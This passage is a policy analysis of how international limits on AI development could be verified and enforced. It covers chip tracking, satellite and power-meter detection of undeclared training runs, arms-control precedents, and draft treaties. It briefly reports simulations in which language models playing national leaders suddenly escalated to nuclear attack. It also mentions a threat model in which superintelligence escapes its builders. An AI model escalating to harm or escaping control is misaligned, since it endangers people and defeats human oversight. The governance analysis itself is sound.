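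Confirming that a country has declared everything remains harder than checking what it has declared. A summary by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, covers 137 countries that had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2024. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it had found no sign that declared material had been diverted, but it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

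### Three tasks for AI inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspection of AI development into tracking new chips, finding existing chips at undeclared sites, and checking what declared sites run. They consider only specialised AI chips, leaving out gaming hardware and ordinary processors. The nuclear methods have rough counterparts:

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI | Where the comparison weakens |
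|---|---|---|
| Declare nuclear material | Declare chips, sites and large training runs | A country can change its training plans in a day |
| Weigh material and check the books | Match chips at each site with factory records | A perfect count of chips does not show what they did |
| Seal containers and install cameras | Show whether anyone has moved or opened equipment | Chips have to keep working, so inspectors cannot simply seal them away |
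| Test particles from surfaces | Repeat part of a declared training run | Computing leaves no dust for inspectors to find years later |
| Request a special inspection | Visit a suspected data centre | The owner may have erased the records |

Tracking new chips looks the most promising because few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, the factories could stop production, though that would be extremely expensive.

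A chip could also help confirm its own location. A trusted computer sends it a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen such computers could confirm chips' locations for less than $1 million over several years.

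Koopmanschap and Barten propose monitoring declared sites with inspectors, cameras, and sensors on power and network cables, and rerunning declared work to check it. If inspectors still had doubts, the operator would switch the chips off. That would certainly stop a forbidden run, but a government might soon leave an agreement if its data centres were repeatedly shut down.

### A training run in numbers

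Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A modern AI chip might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run at that threshold would take a single chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million days. On 10,000 chips, it would take about 290 days.

A site with 10,000 chips of this kind uses about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above roughly this size, because they need cooling equipment that an ordinary building of the same size wouldn't have. In the analysis behind this figure, a program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. One open study with so few small sites can't establish the true limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

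The sites in the table below would use about 100, 10 and 1 megawatts. The lower rows show what happens if better methods reduce the compute a model needs.

| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellites are a serious check on training runs of 10²⁶ operations, because a site small enough to escape them would need most of a year or longer to finish one, giving informants and investigators time to notice it. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, then two years later a site a tenth of the size could produce the same model in the same 290 days. Inspectors could still find the largest runs of the day, but they could miss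 smaller runs capable of producing a model they once considered dangerous.

Inspectors also have less time to respond to a faster run. A site with 100,000 chips is much easier to find than one with 10,000, but it could finish the 10²⁶ run in a month. An inspectorate that took six weeks to arrange a visit would arrive after the run had ended.

### Where the world's chips are

Public sources reveal the location of only a small share of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has identified sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It was looking only for large data centres, so a determined search would find more. It could trace 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are, but inspectors can ask the owners.

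Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. The rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, a respectable result for public research, but a million chips could complete the example run in three days. The missing chips are unlikely to be in one place, but the slower version of the run needs only 10,000. That is 0.05% of the world's stock, so an inventory could be 99.9% complete and still miss them.

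Electricity records narrow the search for data centres somewhat. A 2023 study estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. It estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, and the smaller ones are harder to pick out because many other businesses use that much power.

### Which task fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared sites will become impractical first as the required compute falls. Smaller sites have fewer distinctive features and fewer employees who might report them, and they resemble more innocent buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips even today, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

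The other tasks depend less on size. Inspectors can record each chip at the factory however many the buyer orders, and sensors can monitor each chip at a declared site. Both tasks get more expensive as more organisations become able to break the rules. Secret chip factories might eventually become practical, but they would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

If chip tracking worked, inspectors would need to search mainly for chips made before the agreement. These chips would gradually wear out, which favours starting early. But the danger from them might not fall as fast as their number, because each surviving chip could do more as training methods improved.

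The study's ranking depends on the generous assumption that a full set of monitoring tools is sufficient for declared sites. The study does not examine how China and the United States would check each other's inspectors, and it leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. Finding hidden sites may well be the first task to fail for physical reasons, but checking declared sites could fail sooner if the tools aren't ready.

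### Which hardware checks are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how ready they are for use. The ratings reflect published evidence from April 2026. Some methods appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data, visits by inspectors |
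| Near term | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on customers |
| Needs research and development | Secure meters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only when several governments approve it |

The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are among the least mature. Billing records can help a government supervise its own cloud companies, but a rival would want evidence that neither the company nor its government could have altered. Software that recognises AI training from power and network data has reached 95% accuracy when users cooperated, but researchers have not systematically tested it on users who try to disguise what they are running.

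Secure meters inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in all. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling tenfold every two years, matching the 10²⁶ run would by then take between 1/560 and 1/10,000 as much compute. At 1/10,000, ten chips could do it in a month. The trend may not last that long, but even half the rate would be a serious problem for a fixed limit. The study also warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated in so few companies, which would leave governments fewer places to require the meters.

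The study sets a realistic standard for protecting chips, which is that tampering must leave evidence. A government with specialised laboratories can probably defeat the protection on an individual chip, just as someone can open a container with an IAEA seal on it, but the damage would show. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. This would work less well against a flaw that somebody had built into every chip at the factory.

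### How much a power meter can exclude

While better chips are in development, inspectors could put meters on the power cables of existing data centres. Every operation uses energy, and a meter outside the chip does not depend on the owner's software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much undeclared work these readings could rule out.

Power readings alone reveal little about how much computing a chip has done. The energy that an operation uses varies with conditions the meter doesn't measure, so the same reading can fit very different amounts of computing. The team measured this variation on Nvidia's A100 chip and calculated the most undeclared work the chip could do while its power reading still appeared to match the declared work. The table gives this maximum as a share of the chip's full capacity for the declared kind of work, with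 each row adding to the one above.

| What inspectors know or assume | Undeclared work they cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| Total power, and the kind of arithmetic in the declared work | Up to 116% |
| They can also repeat the declared work under the same conditions | Up to 34% |
| Any undeclared work resembles one of two AI workloads that the team measured | Up to 7.1% |
| The chip was already warmed up and in use | Up to 5.9% |

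The top figure can exceed 100% because a chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. It is a cautious upper limit that real schedules might never reach. In a laboratory test, Kimpson and colleagues showed that at least 41% was possible, so the true worst case lies between these two figures.

The 5.9% figure depends on every check and assumption in the table. To repeat the declared work under the same conditions, inspectors must also know the chip's operating speed, but no method of measuring this from outside is ready for use. The team tested one type of chip, read energy use from the chip's own counter instead of an external meter, and did not extend the result to a whole data centre.

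If 5.9% did hold for a site of 100,000 chips, the unexplained share would equal the work of 5,900 chips, which could complete the 10²⁶ run in about 16 months. The large plutonium plant presents the same difficulty, because a small percentage of a very large quantity is still a lot. Power readings are therefore better as a cross-check on network sensors, cameras and repeated work than as evidence on their own.

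### Counting missiles and checking models

Military systems are harder to verify, because the forbidden feature may exist only in software. Physical objects are much easier to test, as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) shows. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from the outside. The missiles also sat in closed launch canisters, so inspectors could not identify them by sight.

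The SS-20 missile carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they emitted different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could hold a detector near a missile canister and compare the reading with what they expected from an SS-25. The test worked because both governments accepted the physics and nobody could change a missile's warheads after the reading and before the inspectors left.

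Suppose a treaty allowed software that recognises vehicles but banned software that chooses which of them to attack. As with autonomous drones, the weapon would look the same either way, and its owner could change the software after an inspection. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from an American defence think tank, notes that changing the software would be far faster than building missiles. Counting doesn't help either, because inspectors can't tell from one approved copy of a program how many other versions exist.

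A model's behaviour is also harder to measure than the neutrons emitted by a missile. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises and occasionally escalated to nuclear attack, sometimes suddenly. If a model did something dangerous once in 1,000 trials, inspectors who ran 100 trials would miss it about 90% of the time. Examining the model's internal workings might eventually provide better evidence, but experts do not yet agree on how to interpret them.

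CNAS considers four ways around these problems:

- Inspectors could examine the software, perhaps with continuous monitoring for later changes. This would expose weaknesses in the weapon, the same trade-off with secrecy that limits other inspections.
- Governments could restrict physical features. A ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on the intelligent ones.
- They could regulate visible behaviour, such as how close an unmanned ship may come to other vessels.
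- They could restrict the chips or large computing facilities that military AI depends on.

Restricting physical features has the best precedent. Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, including some with conventional warheads, because checking only for nuclear ones would have been harder. Such broad bans also deprive armed forces of weapons that didn't need banning. Rules on behaviour suit ships and aircraft, but not software that advises a general, because foreign governments can't see how it is used. Limits on compute would cover a military frontier model but miss many targeting programs, which developers can train on far fewer chips.

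### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments cannot settle how much certainty is enough, as the dispute that kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty shows. Early that year the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, to check tremors that seismographs could not identify. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations.

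Science alone could not settle the choice between them, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose seismographs recorded 20 tremors of uncertain cause on Soviet territory each year, inspectors chose at random which ones to visit, and a visit always revealed the cause.

| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find at least one | Chance that 7 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
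| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

A government that thought a single secret test would be dangerous could reject both numbers. One that worried only about a long series of tests might accept three inspections, since a 60% risk of exposure would deter most cheats. Better seismology helped the United States accept fewer inspections than it had sought earlier in the talks, when it asked for as many as 20. But the remaining gap also reflected Soviet fear of spies and the limits of what the US Senate would approve.

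The same argument would arise over AI. In the earlier example of State A and State B, inspectors had to catch cheating at least 60% of the time because State B gained 6 if it succeeded and lost 4 if caught. If a secret model were worth 36 instead of 6, inspectors would have to catch cheating at least 90% of the time. Officials who expect superintelligence to decide the next war will therefore demand much stricter inspections than officials who expect a modest commercial lead, even if they agree about what satellites and power meters can detect.

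Opponents of an agreement can treat any conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible, and raise their demands each time the technology improves. Supporters can dismiss a real weakness as a political excuse. Daley proposes that experts agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, repeat one another's tests and publish how uncertain the results are. A trusted panel would handle the sensitive details. For a compute limit, governments would also need to decide how large an undeclared training run must be to matter and how many days they would need to respond to it.

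## Membership, incentives and enforcement

Inspectors can check only the states that let them in, so an agreement to limit AI depends on which states join. A universal agreement is open to every state, a club admits those that share its aims or meet its conditions, and a bilateral agreement has two members.

A country's reason to join an agreement may differ from its reason to comply. Suppose a country would gain 5 from buying advanced chips that only members can buy, and lose 3 from obeying the agreement's limits. Joining and complying would leave it 2 better off. It could also join and secretly ignore the limits, which would avoid the loss of 3, but it would lose the 5 if the other members caught it and stopped the sales. It therefore has a reason to comply only if the chance that they catch it is at least 60%. A benefit that nobody can take back, such as training its officials have already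 completed, is a reason to join but not to comply.

### Where governments can negotiate

| Forum | Speed so far | Coverage | Legitimacy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 11 months from founding to first session | All UN members, civilian AI only | High, since every state can take part | Has met once and cannot make binding rules |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | A year from proposal to signing | 38 founding members, without the United States | Strongest among developing countries | China has ratified and Russia has decided to accept |
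| Like-minded groups, such as the G7 | Five months from the start of the G7's process to its code | Most Western frontier developers | Weak among the countries they leave out | Voluntary codes and test methods |
| China and the United States | About a week from the proposal of an incident channel to agreement | The two leading AI countries | Weak among everyone else | Few published details |

All four moved fairly quickly because they required little of anyone. The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026. International law professor Magliveras (2026) notes that the Dialogue cannot lead to binding law and that the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Its advantage is that countries without AI companies can be heard there, but this gives countries with AI companies no reason to accept limits.

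China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

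By August WAICO had 37 members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Kenya is the only one that also belongs to the network of safety institutes. Xinhua reported 38 members in November. These states are not bound by the agreement until they ratify it, and it takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to the published decision. Russia published its government's decision to accept the agreement on 18 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. It is unclear whether a third state has followed.

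WAICO's council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two thirds of all members are present. Magliveras calculates that 13 of the original 29 states could carry a vote, but a quorum would be 20, and two thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26 and 18 votes would be enough. China would have no formal veto, unlike states in the talks on autonomous weapons, which the consensus rule has held up. China would still have considerable influence as the host and the source of much of the expertise.

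The organisation gives developing countries good reasons to join. It is meant to train officials, match suppliers of AI with buyers and encourage open-source work, and China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Its functions include aligning rules and technical standards, but Magliveras describes no inspections or penalties. It therefore has little to enforce so far. SESEC asks whether members will adopt standards led by China. They could do so without being required to if China supplies the training and technology.

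Groups of like-minded states have also avoided firm obligations. The G7's code is voluntary, and the safety institutes publish test methods without setting limits. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, concluded a binding convention on AI in 2024, but according to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026 and none had ratified it. Outsiders may also see such groups as self-serving. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's complaint that the United States relies on export controls and exclusive small groups. The institute is not neutral, but a group of rich countries that limited everyone else's AI would struggle to show that it wasn't protecting its own companies.

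The forum should depend on the rule. A limit on the largest training runs could begin with China and the United States, because few other countries can afford such runs. Rules against the misuse of models that anyone can download need much wider membership.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanged

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries two sets of terms. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and could expect help in obtaining it. Members could export nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons only if it would be subject to inspection there.

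Countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for access to civilian nuclear technology. They also wanted their neighbours to give up the bomb, and many could rely on American or Soviet protection. The treaty now has 191 parties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. They add that India, Israel and Pakistan acquired weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving.

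The reward sometimes worked against the treaty's purpose. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full safeguards, so India gained much of the treaty's main commercial benefit without joining.

A country's incentive to comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on how other governments respond to a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But the council's five permanent members, each of which has a veto, are also the five countries that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Any country can leave the treaty with three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

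### How the Montreal Protocol brought in outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It combined three mechanisms:

- **Trade restrictions.** Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later stopped selling to them and buying products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. Each new member made the market open to outsiders smaller.
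- **Help for poorer members.** Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund to pay the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.
- **Adjustable limits.** The first version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members moved to a complete phase-out by 2000 and then brought the date forward to 1996. A qualified majority can tighten the limits on a listed chemical for every member without new ratifications, but adding a chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

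The Montreal Protocol treats most breaches as problems to fix. A ten-member committee examines a country's failure to meet its limits, and the member countries decide on a response together. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline, they combined financial help with restrictions on its exports, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

The chemical industry made this much easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes, and American companies that were regulated at home wanted their foreign competitors regulated too. A country that gave up training more powerful AI could keep using existing models and build specialised ones, but there is no harmless substitute for superintelligence.

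### Chips, models, markets and money

Governments could offer several benefits to members of an AI agreement.

| Benefit | Who could offer it | Could members withdraw it from a cheat? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The United States, Taiwan and other countries in the supply chain | New deliveries, but not chips already installed | The same chips could train a forbidden model |
| Use of advanced models online | Countries with frontier developers | Yes, almost at once | Worth little to a country with good models of its own |
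| Access to markets | Large economies | Yes, at some cost to their own businesses | Software crosses borders easily |
| Money, training or a share of profits | Rich members | Only future payments | Probably small beside the value of leading in AI |

Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material in AI, and they carry a similar risk of diversion. A country could put chips supplied for civilian use to military use, as India did when it used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Online access to models is safer because the provider can monitor use and cut it off, but a country whose hospitals and ministries depended on a foreign model would give the provider a great deal of power over it.

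Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and others which found that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included means of enforcement. The aviation-style proposal to ban imports from uncertified countries would use trade as a means of enforcement, though it would put little pressure on China or the United States.

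The Montreal Protocol's adjustable limits may be easier to copy than its trade rules. Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would revise compute limits once a year, or even every couple of months, to keep up with better training methods. Parliaments could not ratify changes that often. A vote that bound every member would be fast enough, but China and the United States would probably each insist on a veto.

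### Pausing development when tests fail

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, which would allow powerful models unless testing found an unacceptable risk:

1. AI safety institutes choose a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. A developer that plans to exceed the threshold undergoes audits of its security and management, possibly by accredited private firms.
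3. Safety institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. They can also require the developer to argue, with evidence, that the risks stay below set levels.
4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the states that belong to the treaty must make sure that development pauses.

The draft leaves the compute threshold open. The proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000, so governments could agree to the treaty and still disagree about which models it covers. The treaty would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models, and unlike several of the other proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites.

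Under this arrangement, the institutes judge the risk and governments enforce the pause, which separates the scientific decision from the political one. But Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, and that others would then have to recognise its results. A Chinese institute, for example, would then have to rely on an American institute's tests of American models. The draft does not explain what happens if the institutes disagree, and it sets no penalty for a government that refuses to order a pause.

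The evidence might also be too weak for such an expensive decision. Britain's safety institute has said tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A bad result can also be ambiguous, because a model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help an amateur build a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a suggestion to design tests that would convince politicians, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps untrained people make a weapon.

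A leading country might accept this treaty because it would restrict the country relatively little until something went wrong. The country could keep building better models as long as they passed the required tests, and it would gain some assurance that its rivals were testing theirs. Even so, the draft's supporters accept that governments may not act until they see concrete harm. The breach of Hugging Face in 2026 provided limited evidence about whether harm would prompt action. Soon afterwards, China and the United States agreed on an incident channel but did not agree on any new limits.

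### Stopping before superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do not think tests can give enough warning. They expect superintelligence built with current methods to threaten human extinction. Their November 2025 draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
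| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report their code and data in advance, use only approved methods and accept monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited, with the same exceptions |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. Countries would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations.

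Better methods would soon weaken that protection. If the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, the 16 chips could match the same model in less than seven months after two years of progress. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, and inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This rule is probably the draft's hardest to enforce, because researchers can take ideas elsewhere without moving any equipment.

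China and the United States would form an executive council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would monitor training and propose changes to the rules. Its director could tighten a threshold for 30 days in an emergency, but keeping the change longer would require the council's agreement. Every training run in the monitored range would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could stop a Brazilian company from training a medium-sized model. Brazil might accept this in return for chips, security and continued access to AI, but it would have little say over the rules.

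The draft makes breaches easier to define by presuming that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended. Breaches are harder to find when the suspect is a founder. The council approves special inspections and makes its active decisions by consensus, so China or the United States could apparently block an inspection of itself. To compensate, the draft lets both countries gather their own evidence, but either might then act on intelligence it would not share.

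Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the offending project by other means. They would deny chips to countries that stayed outside. China and the United States together could put enormous pressure on a small country in this way. But either would risk a war by disabling a data centre in the other, so the threat is least credible between these two countries, where the agreement most needs it.

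Scher and colleagues propose reaching this agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding more demanding steps as political support grows, though they acknowledge that this support does not exist yet. They concede that the plan would mean giving up the American lead, could expose sensitive information and could help authoritarian governments, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

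Some critics would go further and dismantle the chip industry, because a country that kept its chips could leave the agreement and quickly resume training. Scher and colleagues prefer to let people keep using existing AI and to rely on monitoring and enforcement to stop anyone who resumes training.

### A country that expects to stay ahead

A country that expects a lasting lead has little reason to sign either draft. In the RAND model, coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If an agreement to share the benefits were worth 7 to each country, two countries with equal chances of winning would both prefer it to racing, which would be worth an average of 6 to each. If one country had a 90% chance of winning, racing would be worth an average of 9.2 to it and 2.8 to its rival. The rival would still want to sign, but the leader would sign only if it thought racing would also harm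 both countries by more than 2.2 each.

The leading country may also doubt that the danger is as large as supporters of a treaty believe, or trust its own laboratories to control it. By joining, it would then give up a large advantage to prevent something it considers unlikely, in exchange for promises it could not fully check. American policy is consistent with this reasoning, since President Trump has said he wants to leave AI as it is.

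The United States' lead in AI may be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without making others do the same, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. A narrow lead makes a permanent victory less likely, but a government might still believe that six months would be enough if AI began to automate its own development.

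Another reply is that a leader can get better terms before its rivals catch up. The United States did this with Intelsat, and the nuclear powers wrote a treaty that let them keep their weapons. While other countries still wanted its chips, an American government that expected its lead to shrink could offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections. It would have less to offer once China could make enough chips of its own. This argument is convincing unless the leader expects to pull further ahead.

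Supporters also point to the risk of losing control. If superintelligence would escape whoever built it, coming first is not worth 10, and the leader should want an agreement as much as anyone. This is the best answer to the objection, but it depends on what the leader believes about the danger. Trade benefits and voting shares can persuade smaller countries to join, but they are unlikely to outweigh the value a confident leader places on winning.

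Two governments that disagreed about the danger of AI could still sign a conditional agreement now, specifying which test results would require a pause, especially if each expected its own models to pass. They would have the most reason to break the agreement when a model failed a test, since that model might also be the most powerful one. A public commitment, with foreign inspectors already on site, would at least make it harder to hide the failure and keep training.

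## What past agreements can teach

Forecasts of whether countries would join an AI agreement, and keep to it when it became burdensome, rest mostly on what happened to earlier agreements. People use these precedents either to borrow a mechanism, such as tamper-evident seals, random inspections or a fund for poorer members, or to predict an outcome. For example, they may argue that a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep the number of countries with superintelligence small, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

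A mechanism from a past agreement can be reused if the conditions that make it work exist in the new case. A seal, for example, works on a rack of chips much as it does on a container of plutonium, despite their other differences. Predicting a new agreement's outcome from a past one requires much more similarity, because states' motives, their alternatives and the members' power to punish cheating must all be similar, and even then the past outcome may have been luck.

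The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends learning from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can take each other to binding arbitration. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that this mechanism depends on reciprocity. Members have exchanged concessions, so a country that loses access to a market can withdraw access in return. A country whose rival trains a forbidden model has no such remedy, because training one too would add to the danger both had agreed to avoid. Even in trade, enforcement is not secure, since the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

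A treaty can also look well designed because the problem it addresses is easy. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes research that calls a problem benign when countries want the same thing and malign as their interests move apart. Some researchers consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community, whose members met their targets quickly. Chloride pollution in shared rivers is more malign because it sets upstream countries against downstream ones. A treaty for a malign problem could therefore fail even if it copied every clause of the ozone treaty.

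### Six questions to ask of a precedent

1. How visible is the activity? If outsiders can see it, an agreement may need few inspectors.
2. How much civilian value does it have? The more hospitals and businesses depend on a technology, the more a ban costs, and the more innocent activity inspectors have to sort through.
3. How many actors are capable of it? Three or four can bargain directly, but a rule for hundreds needs wide membership.
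4. Who owns it? A government can order its army to comply, but it has to regulate a company, which may lobby or leave.
5. How quickly does it change? A limit that makes sense at the signing may be useless by the time parliaments ratify it.
6. How large is the prize for being first? A larger prize calls for a better chance of catching cheats, or heavier penalties.

The answers can't be combined into a single score, because one bad answer can make an agreement fail. A precedent that resembles AI only in how visible it is may offer many lessons about inspection but none about penalties.

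The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, reports that tougher inspection does not shrink the membership of arms control agreements, partly because armies, which own most of the weapons, cannot move to a country with laxer rules. Companies can move, and the centre sees some evidence that European rules are already pushing them out: Meta withheld a model from the EU, and dozens of firms asked in 2025 for a delay to the EU's AI law. This evidence is thin, because a company can withhold a product or lobby against a law without moving its laboratory.

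### Counting oversight in 128 agreements

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the centre's database of arms control agreements since 1817, first released in June 2024 and extended a year later. In April 2026, about 60 professionals, researchers and students spent two days working with the data. One team's paper, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight.

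| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and checks what states report |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves, and nobody checks |
| Consultation | States can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows |
| None | The agreement provides for no oversight |

Nearly 40% of the agreements studied had no oversight, which made this the most common level. States concluded 17 of the agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

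The 40% figure is less alarming than it sounds. It is a share of agreements, mislabeled in one of the article's headings as a share of "all regulated weapons", and minor agreements count as much as major ones. Some agreements also need no formal oversight. For example, in 1817 Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, where each could see the other's ships from the shore. The team also uses "independent" loosely. Its examples of independent inspection include the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which relied on satellites and had no inspectors.

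A second study, *Trust but Quantify* by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scores verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on six features. The number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access get the most weight (2.0 each), followed by whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover (1.5 each). The independence of the inspectors and provisions for satellites and similar national means get less weight.

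| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Treaty on Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

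Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions. Miars and colleagues think politics explains the scores better than danger does. The two superpowers could each demand as much access as they gave, while agreements among many states had weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

The team chose the weights itself, and its online tool sensibly lets readers change them. But the Antarctic Treaty, which lets its main members inspect any station on the continent at any time, scores slightly below a convention with no inspectors, so the scores should not be used to decide close comparisons. They also measure what a treaty provides for, which may differ from what happens. New START still has the second-highest score, although *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) records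 that Russia no longer allowed inspections under it by 2023.

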